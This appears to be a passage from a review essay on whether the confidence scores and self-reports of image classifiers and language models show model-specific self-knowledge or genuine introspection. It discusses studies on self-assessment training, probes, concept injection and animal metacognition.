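Moran and Whiting also selected a few models of middling accuracy and asked each the same yes/no question 20 times, using the share of yeses as a finer confidence score. They compared this score with the average judgement of all the models. For a third score, they trained a simple statistical classifier on features of the question and of the reasoning before the model's yes or no, such as the reasoning's length and the number of words like "maybe" in it. The table gives each score's area for predicting whether the named model was correct.

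| Benchmark | Model | Own judgement | Average of all models | Text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
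| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The average of all the models' judgements did better than the model's own judgement in six of the seven rows and practically tied in the other. This doesn't rule out individuation. Averaging reduces noise, so a model's own judgement might contain some information about itself and still do worse than a less noisy estimate of general difficulty. Combining the two scores would show whether a model's own judgement adds anything to the consensus, but Moran and Whiting don't report that test.

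The text features did much better than the model's own judgement on LegalBench, which suggests that a yes or no can leave out useful information. Other research supports this. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked the small language model Gemma 3 4B for trivia answers with a percentage confidence. The stated confidence had an AUROC2 of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a score based on the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply and 0.837 for a simple classifier reading one of its middle layers.

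Moran and Whiting's result therefore applies to yes-or-no judgements that models gave in words, mostly before answering, with a slight preference for yes counted the same as near certainty. An image classifier's margin is a continuous number calculated along with the answer, and it could be specific to the individual model even if these judgements are not. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids self-reports and instead tests whether models can *use* knowledge of their internal states. It finds increasingly strong evidence of some such abilities in leading models released since early 2024.

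### Training a readout to predict errors

If a system's ordinary confidence is poor, a researcher can train a better score. In 2010 the cognitive scientists Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans described pairs of networks in which the second learned to bet on whether the first's answer was right. Corbière's ConfidNet applied a similar idea to modern image classifiers, and Corbière found that it detected errors better than strong existing scores, both for whole images and for separate regions of a street scene.

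The more recent *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trains language models to judge their own answers. Each model answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, is asked whether it knows the answer. A "yes" scores 2 points if the model's answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, while a "no" scores 1 point either way. If p is the chance of being right, "yes" scores 2p on average, which is more than "no" scores whenever p is above one half. The training method adds random noise to the model's weights to make many variants, then moves the weights towards the variants that scored best.

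| Model | d′ of self-assessment, before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

Here d′ measures how well the yeses and noes separate right answers from wrong ones. After training, these small models scored about as high as GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95) did without that training. Most of the small models also became more accurate, so the before and after figures are based on different sets of errors.

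A model could do well at self-assessment by learning which trivia questions are hard for everyone. The researchers tried to rule this out by first teaching a model invented facts and then training its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Its self-assessment improved on the invented facts too. This makes it less likely that the model relied on how familiar a question sounded, but some invented facts may be easier for any model to memorise. A second model that had learned the same facts would be a better control.

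Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched how often it was right in ten attempts at each question. The preregistered version failed, and AUROC2 fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Cacioli had kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly every training example taught it to report high confidence. Training on all 2,000 questions raised AUROC2 to 0.774 on new questions. The resulting model almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right 22% of the time when it reported 5% and 77% of the time when it reported 95%. Its overall accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

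As a control, Cacioli trained another copy with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions, which gave an AUROC2 of 0.501. This shows that the model learned something from the real targets and not just a format. But shuffling breaks the targets' link to shared difficulty as well as to anything specific to Gemma, so the control can't distinguish between the two. Training Gemma on another model's success rates would help distinguish them.

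### Can an outsider predict the errors as well?

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct. In one version the predictor received only the question, and in the other it also received the answer.

| Whose correctness | What the predictor saw | AUROC, Qwen predicting | AUROC, Llama predicting |
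|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | question only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama | question only | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen | question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama | question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted correctness better than Llama in every row, even for Llama's own answers. The difference was largest when the answer was visible, probably because Qwen has learned more of the material and can check whether an answer is right.

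Averaging over the two models removes this general advantage. Self-prediction then beats cross-prediction by about 0.01 when the predictor sees only the question, but is worse by about 0.02 when it also sees the answer. A smaller Qwen and Llama show the same pattern, with differences of about 0.01 each way. The test had about 3,500 questions, so gaps this small could be due to chance. When Xiao and colleagues tested five models without any training, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five.

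They also trained Qwen3-8B on the past results of eight models, including itself. It then predicted its own correctness better than a copy trained only on its own results (0.867 vs. 0.835). The version trained on all eight models had about eight times as many training examples, which may explain the gain, but the result shows that other models' successes and failures are useful for predicting a model's own.

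These comparisons include the questions on which the models agree, which could hide a real advantage. To address this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the inner states that different models produce when they read a question. Each probe predicted whether one particular model would answer correctly. Across all questions, probes usually predicted a model's correctness no better from its own states than from another model's. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

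On questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly, a model's own states predicted its correctness slightly better than an outsider's for facts, but no better for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual success depends on what a particular model has memorised, while mathematical difficulty lies in the problem's structure. They describe the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that it closes about 5% of the gap between the best outsider's area under the curve and a perfect 1. On TriviaQA, the average gain in area for each of four models was between 0.015 and 0.034.

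This advantage is less impressive given the actual areas. The published gains and percentages imply that probes on a model's own states reached only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these contested questions, where 0.5 means that a score fits both models' answers equally well. Some of the advantage also comes from a weakness in the outside probe. If a probe on B's states partly detects whether *B* will succeed, it will be wrong about A exactly where the two models differ. The results suggest that the inner states contain some model-specific information about factual questions, but very little.

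Comparing two attempts at the same question also removes differences in difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on the inner states of a small reasoning model during the first 48 words or word pieces of its reasoning, before it stated an answer. When one attempt at a logic question succeeded and another failed, the probe gave the successful one a higher score 74% of the time. With only 73 such pairs, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 64% and 84%.

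Question difficulty can't explain this result, because both attempts are at the same question. But a separate language model that read only the text of the attempts did about as well. The probe may therefore be detecting how a particular attempt is going, which is also evident from the text, rather than information only the model has.

Evidence is mixed on whether models can predict their own *behaviour*, as opposed to their correctness. In *Looking Inward* (2024), most models predicted their own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour did, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves are more useful for prediction than explanations by other models. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no difference between models trained on their own behaviour and models trained on each other's, and *Evaluating and Improving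 LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) finds no consistent difference. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did when both had the same record of that model's past behaviour.

### Should the definition require individuation?

The case for requiring a score to reflect the system's own competence starts with the word "own" in Cacioli's definition. If a score fits another system's answers just as well, it seems odd to say that it tracks the readout's own correctness. The distinction also matters to someone choosing, for each question, between two equally accurate models. They need to know which model is more likely to be right, and a measure of shared difficulty can't show that.

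But shared difficulty is enough for many other purposes. A hospital that sends uncertain scans to a radiologist needs to know which answers are likely to be wrong, even if every other classifier would fail on the same scans. Difficulty can also help decide when to pass a question from a weak model to a stronger one. Bao and colleagues sent the stronger model the questions on which the weak model's answers were moderately inconsistent, because the stronger model often failed on the hardest ones too. Their method was 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative they tried.

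A more basic objection is that individuation depends on which other systems are in the comparison. An exact copy of a classifier makes the same mistakes, so the original's score fits both sets of answers equally well. The original is then no longer individuated, although nothing about it has changed. Shared difficulty also depends on which models are used to measure it, even when none is a copy of another. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on one set of problems but only 0.52 on the other.

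Individuation is therefore better left out of the definition and reported separately, with the comparison systems named. This would be easy for image classifiers. A researcher could train a second network from a different random seed and compute the first network's AUROC2 on the photographs that exactly one of them classifies correctly. A value near 0.5 would mean that the score predicts the first network's successes no better than the second's.

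## Why discrimination does not show introspective access

A confidence score can be specific to one network and still not come from introspection. Someone who sees the score drop whenever the network makes a mistake may conclude that the network examines its own workings and notices when something goes wrong. The argument against this conclusion is short:

1. Introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access to one's own internal states, and second-order computation over them.
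2. A score computed from the same evidence as the answer, such as distance from the decision boundary, already separates right answers from wrong ones.
3. Type-2 discrimination therefore does not establish introspection.

A high AUROC2 can't show whether a network introspects, because a system without introspection can have one too. This leaves open whether any network introspects.

### Two conditions for introspection

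Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set out both conditions. *Privileged access* means that a report relies on internal states that carry information the input alone doesn't provide. If a network's confidence depended only on how blurred each photograph was, anyone could produce the same scores by looking at the photographs.

This condition is hard to apply to a classifier, because the photograph and the weights together determine every internal state. Singh and colleagues cite a stricter test by Siyuan Song and colleagues, which requires a system's reports to be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less. Anyone with the weights can recompute a softmax score with no more computation than the network uses, so a score may detect errors very well and still fail this test. Language models can fail it too. *Agentic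 Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed and reports that models' judgements about grammar matched their own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

*Second-order computation* works on representations of the system's own task representations. "My answer was a guess" has this kind of content, whereas "that is a cat" is about an animal. Using internal states is not enough to make a computation second-order, since every layer of a network uses the states of the layer before it. A language model labels a film review as positive by using its own hidden states, but, as Singh and colleagues point out, nobody takes this to show that it introspects on them. They compare this to the difference between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a "reflective" program, which can also obtain descriptions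 of those values and act on them.

Even an accurate self-description may not involve second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. If tampering usually makes the state larger, the rule will detect tampering reliably without monitoring anything as such. A similar rule could make the cat classifier print "I may be wrong" whenever its top probability is below 0.6. Although that sentence is about the classifier, the rule ranks the answers exactly as a 0.6 threshold with no message would, so the AUROC2 is the same.

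Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They would be more persuaded by a signal that responded to many kinds of abnormal processing, or one that the system used, for example in deciding whether to hedge. It would also help to separate the signal from its usual trigger. For the threshold rule, that would mean testing it on large states that had not been tampered with and on states that had been tampered with but kept the same size.

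### Looser accounts of self-knowledge

Many philosophers would reject such a demanding definition. Singh and colleagues are thinking of theories in which people know their own minds through an inner sense or higher-order thoughts. But Peter Carruthers holds that people infer their own mental states in the same way they infer other people's. Alex Byrne holds that someone who wants to know whether they believe it will rain should consider whether it will rain. Other philosophers require only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes.

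On Byrne's account, a person thinks about the weather and concludes "I believe it will rain", which is a belief about themselves. A softmax readout has no corresponding step, even though the probability that the animal is a cat also serves as confidence in the answer "cat". Carruthers's account sets a stricter condition, since the system would have to treat its own behaviour as evidence about its internal states.

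The causal account is the most serious challenge to the first premise. A softmax score depends causally on the logits, so if it counts as a report about them, ordinary classifiers introspect, including the sentiment classifier. That makes the term much less interesting. Even then, the classifier would count as introspecting because of the causal link alone. Another score computed from the same logits could have the same link but an AUROC2 of 0.5, which would make it useless for finding errors. Discrimination would therefore be irrelevant to introspection even on the loosest of these accounts.

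### First-order and second-order models of confidence

The second premise follows from the ideal-observer calculation, which used only distance from the criterion. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call this a *first-order model*, because the same internal evidence produces both the decision and the confidence. Suppose dots on a screen drift left or right, which the model codes as −1 and +1. The observer receives this value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and answers "right" if the result x is above zero. If both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

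confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−2|x|/σ²)]

This is the softmax formula for two classes whose logits differ by 2|x|/σ². With σ = 1 and x = 0.5, confidence is 73%.

Fleming and Daw explain their *second-order model* with two people. Both watch the dots, but one answers and the other rates the chance that the answer is right. The rater sees the answer and has their own noisy impression of the dots, which is correlated with the other person's. From these, the rater works out

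P(direction | impression, answer) ∝ P(direction | impression) × P(answer | impression, direction)

The last term is the chance that the other person would give this answer if the dots moved in that direction. Fleming and Daw propose that people can judge their own decisions in the same way, using evidence that partly differs from the evidence behind the decision.

Suppose both impressions have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the answer is "right". If the second-order rater's impression is exactly zero, the rater is 69% confident, because the answer is itself evidence about the dots. A first-order observer with the same impression would be 50% confident. If the rater's impression is −1, confidence falls to 34%, and the rater concludes that the answer was probably wrong.

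A *postdecisional* model, in which more evidence arrives after the decision, lies between these two models. The three models make different predictions about only some findings.

| Finding | First-order | Postdecisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | yes | yes | yes |
| Clearer stimuli raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones | yes | yes | yes |
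| Confidence in one of two options can fall below 50% after choosing it | no | yes | yes |
| Making the choice itself affects confidence | no | no | yes |

The first-order model also produces the pattern in the second row, which looks like self-monitoring. When the dots clearly move left, noise rarely pushes the evidence above zero. When it does, the evidence usually ends up only slightly above zero, so these mistakes have low confidence.

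The third row counts against a purely first-order account of people, because they often realise they have pressed the wrong key almost as soon as they press it. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment relevant to the fourth row, in which participants judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied earlier. Those who rated their confidence after deciding distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better than those who rated it before. Their confidence was also lower overall, as the model predicts, but this difference was not statistically significant.

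Later results mostly agree. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which people's metacognitive efficiency rose when they could use information from their own action, but their overall confidence fell in only one of them. Fleming also describes a study in which magnetic stimulation of the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, made people's confidence less predictive of their accuracy.

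People's confidence therefore seems to involve more than first-order evidence, at least some of the time. A higher AUROC2 would not have shown this, because a second-order observer whose separate evidence is very noisy can have a lower AUROC2 than a first-order observer with the same accuracy. The M-ratio would not have shown it either, because both postdecisional and second-order observers can have values above 1.

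Psychologists have to infer from behaviour and brain activity how confidence arises, but anyone can inspect the program behind a softmax readout. The first-order model is correct for this readout by construction, and the readout can never assign another class a higher probability than the one it has chosen. ConfidNet is closer to the second-order model because it estimates a probability that the classifier produced, but its AUROC2 doesn't show whether it represents that probability as the classifier's or simply responds to difficult images.

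### Accurate self-reports without discrimination

A system can also report its internal states accurately without being able to identify its mistakes. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person was choosing something, such as a flat or a refrigerator, and had five randomly chosen weights for features such as price. The weights never appeared in the training examples, so the models could learn them only from the choices.

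When asked how heavily they weighted each feature, the models gave figures that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their actual choices. Training them to report other weights accurately raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. But the weights for choosing flats are the same for every pair of flats. A perfect report of them is therefore constant from one choice to the next, and as a confidence score within that task it would have an AUROC2 of 0.5. (Plunkett and colleagues note that the training may have given the models stored facts about themselves, so even these accurate reports may not involve monitoring.)

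*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) measures these abilities separately. Ferrara altered the internal states of language models while they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. A model trained to report such changes was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. If the alterations did not affect its answers, those reports would contain no information about which answers were correct. If the alterations caused mistakes, the reports would help identify those mistakes, but not the ones the model makes without interference.

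Without this training, none of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters reported the changes better than chance (AUROC 0.5007), although simple classifiers could detect them from the models' internal states. One, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration and separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. This drop doesn't require second-order computation, because an alteration could lower confidence by damaging the evidence, as blurring a photograph would.

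### Self-predictions from the input alone

Some researchers have tested introspection more directly by asking language models to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave models sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" and sorted the sentences into two groups according to a pattern in a model's internal activity. Given some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences with accuracy well above chance.

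Singh and colleagues tested whether the task required privileged access. They trained simple classifiers on the fixed codes that the model assigns to words before its first layer. The labels were derived from the main patterns in the model's hidden states, but these classifiers predicted them as well as the model did, or better. The wording of the sentences was therefore enough to predict the labels.

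They got a similar result for a study of conflicting beliefs, in which a model that can name the capital of France might be given a text in which the capital is Rome. The labels sorted how strongly the model's states favoured the true or the false answer into three categories. For the true answer, Gemma-3-27B predicted 48% of its own labels correctly, while a classifier given only the codes for "France" and "Rome", without the text, predicted 57%.

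In another control, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before using them to define the pattern, so the resulting groups no longer had an obvious meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common group. This is weaker evidence against introspection, because an arbitrary pattern may be hard to learn from a few examples even for a system with access to it. The word-code classifiers matter more because they show that success on the original tasks doesn't require privileged access. Singh and colleagues don't claim that every task of this kind must have the same flaw.

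Privileged access also wouldn't be enough to show introspective access. A model could gain the self-prediction advantage reported in *Looking Inward* by working out what it would answer and then identifying the requested property of that answer. Although no other model can run exactly the same process, the process doesn't have to represent the model's own states.

### Injected concepts and imitation tampering

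Concept injection avoids the problem with the input by changing a model's internal states without changing the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's states as it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its states for a control text. Adding the difference to the model's states in another conversation injects the idea of capital letters. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

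Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In one trial, Opus 4.1 began its reply by reporting an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away.

Lindsey requires more than accuracy for introspective awareness. A model's report must depend causally on the state it describes, and the influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also register a fact about its state instead of just turning the state into words. A model pushed towards the word "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without recognising anything. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought makes this shortcut harder, because a push towards "love" doesn't supply the answer "yes".

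Lindsey says the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last requirement, that the mechanism could be shallow and specialised, and that the models still usually fail. Models also add details about their supposed experience that they may have made up. Lindsey makes no claim about human-like self-awareness.

Singh and colleagues accept that injection meets the condition of privileged access but say it does not test second-order computation. In an experiment with only normal and injected trials, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials. To separate the two, the researchers added trials in which the prompt imitated tampering by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were not changed.

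Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, but they found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on normal and injected trials. Both models often described the imitation trials as injections. When "manipulated prompt" was offered as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also passed the original test and failed the new one.

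Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, point to a gap in this control. A manipulated prompt also changes a model's internal states, so the model might detect the change correctly and be wrong only about its source. Singh and colleagues concede that genuine monitoring could coexist with this confusion. The control therefore shows that the reports don't track tampering in particular, but it can't rule out monitoring.

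Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also have evidence against the idea that models detect only a general abnormality. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about them. When the prompt included a document explaining how introspection might work, injection raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Under the best of 24 prompts, the model's late layers carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected. A signal only that something is unusual could not identify the concept. But they offer a first-order explanation, in which the concept persists in the model's states and later processing reads it, and explicitly do not claim second-order monitoring.

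Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report meets criteria like Lindsey's. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Random changes of the same size did not produce this result.

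Zou and colleagues first selected the concepts that models located most accurately, so these figures don't describe typical concepts. They also found that one small group of components affected whether the model reported a change and another affected which position it named. A set of ten first-order detectors, one for each position, could in principle perform the same task. Much of their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is therefore about whether such a detector counts as introspective.

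Singh and colleagues treat *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, as a first step towards the evidence they want. The paper traces detection in Gemma3-27B to features that respond to injected concepts and suppress a default answer of "no". Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported detecting an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The mechanism is more complicated than a single threshold on the size of a state, but this doesn't show that any part of it represents the model's states as the model's own.

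### The same dispute about animals

Researchers have had a similar argument about animals for more than 20 years. In 2001 Robert Hampton reported an experiment in which rhesus monkeys could either take a memory test about a picture they had seen or opt out for a less attractive reward. The monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they couldn't avoid, as *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes. In another experiment, described in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, monkeys answered first and then bet on their answer, and chose the riskier bet more often when they were right. These bets are Type-2 judgements, and they would produce an AUROC2 above 0.5.

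J. David Smith and colleagues treated such behaviour as a sign that animals monitor their own uncertainty. Carruthers replied in 2008 that first-order states could explain the behaviour. A monkey with a weak memory of a picture may avoid the test because the memory is weak, without representing that it is weak. Fleming similarly says that an animal can solve opt-out tasks using either uncertainty about the world or confidence in its own decision, and that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish the two.

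Harder tests didn't end the disagreement. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five images and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys were more likely to avoid the test when the two images had appeared close together in the sequence, and they also made more mistakes on those pairs. Templer and colleagues say that their method assesses a capacity to introspect about memory. But such pairs may leave weaker evidence about their order, in which case Carruthers's explanation would still apply.

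Evidence from the brain helped more. Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported in 2008 that neurons in a rat's orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, showed statistical signs of confidence as the rat sorted smells. One common sign is that clearer stimuli raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. Fleming and Daw's first-order model also produces that pattern, so the pattern can't settle whether the rat has introspective access. In a later experiment, which Fleming also describes, researchers temporarily shut down this region. The rats chose as accurately as before, but their willingness to wait for a reward tracked their accuracy less closely.

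That result separates the mechanisms for confidence and choice, which is the kind of evidence Singh and colleagues ask for in language models. But separate mechanisms do not prove second-order computation. Deleting the line of code that computes a classifier's confidence margin would leave all its answers unchanged, but this would not show that the code performed introspection.

Researchers have thus agreed on what counts as successful confidence behaviour in monkeys while disagreeing about what causes it. Cacioli's definition lets researchers do the same for classifiers. Such a definition would have been of little use to the animal researchers, though, if they had assumed that the word "metacognitive" already specified the mechanism.

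### Does the word mislead?

A critic might accept all of this and still object that "metacognition" suggests self-awareness, since a disclaimer in the paper won't reach people who read only the title. *Metacognition in LLMs* finds no agreed definition for language models, which makes the problem worse. Some researchers use the word for any process in which a model revises its output, and others for an assessment based on internal representations. "Introspection" has the same problem. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest "concept-specific intervention reporting" as another name for what they measure, but keep "introspection" because it is established.

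Fleming's use of "metacognition" gives Cacioli some support. Fleming says that sensitivity to uncertainty alone isn't evidence of metacognition, but counts confidence in one's own decision as a basic form of it. That confidence can be only a minor transformation of the evidence, and it doesn't require an elaborate model of oneself. The classifier is still a borderline case, because its softmax probability becomes a judgement about the answer only through the researcher's use of it.

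The best defence of the definition is that it is explicit, measurable, and covers what people need to decide which answers to trust. As Servajean and Servajean argue, that decision doesn't require a theory of how the confidence arises, and explaining the mechanism would not replace the measurement.

That defence works for the measure but is less convincing for the name. The mechanism matters once conditions differ from those of the test. If a scanner fault produces marks that look like pneumonia, a softmax readout may give a wrong answer with high confidence, because the misleading evidence affects both the answer and the confidence. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, an observer whose confidence draws on evidence partly independent of the decision's has a chance of noticing the mistake, and that chance disappears as the two sources of evidence become identical. A doctor who takes "metacognitive"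 to mean that the software checks its own work might expect a warning here, although the software has no separate evidence to check it against.
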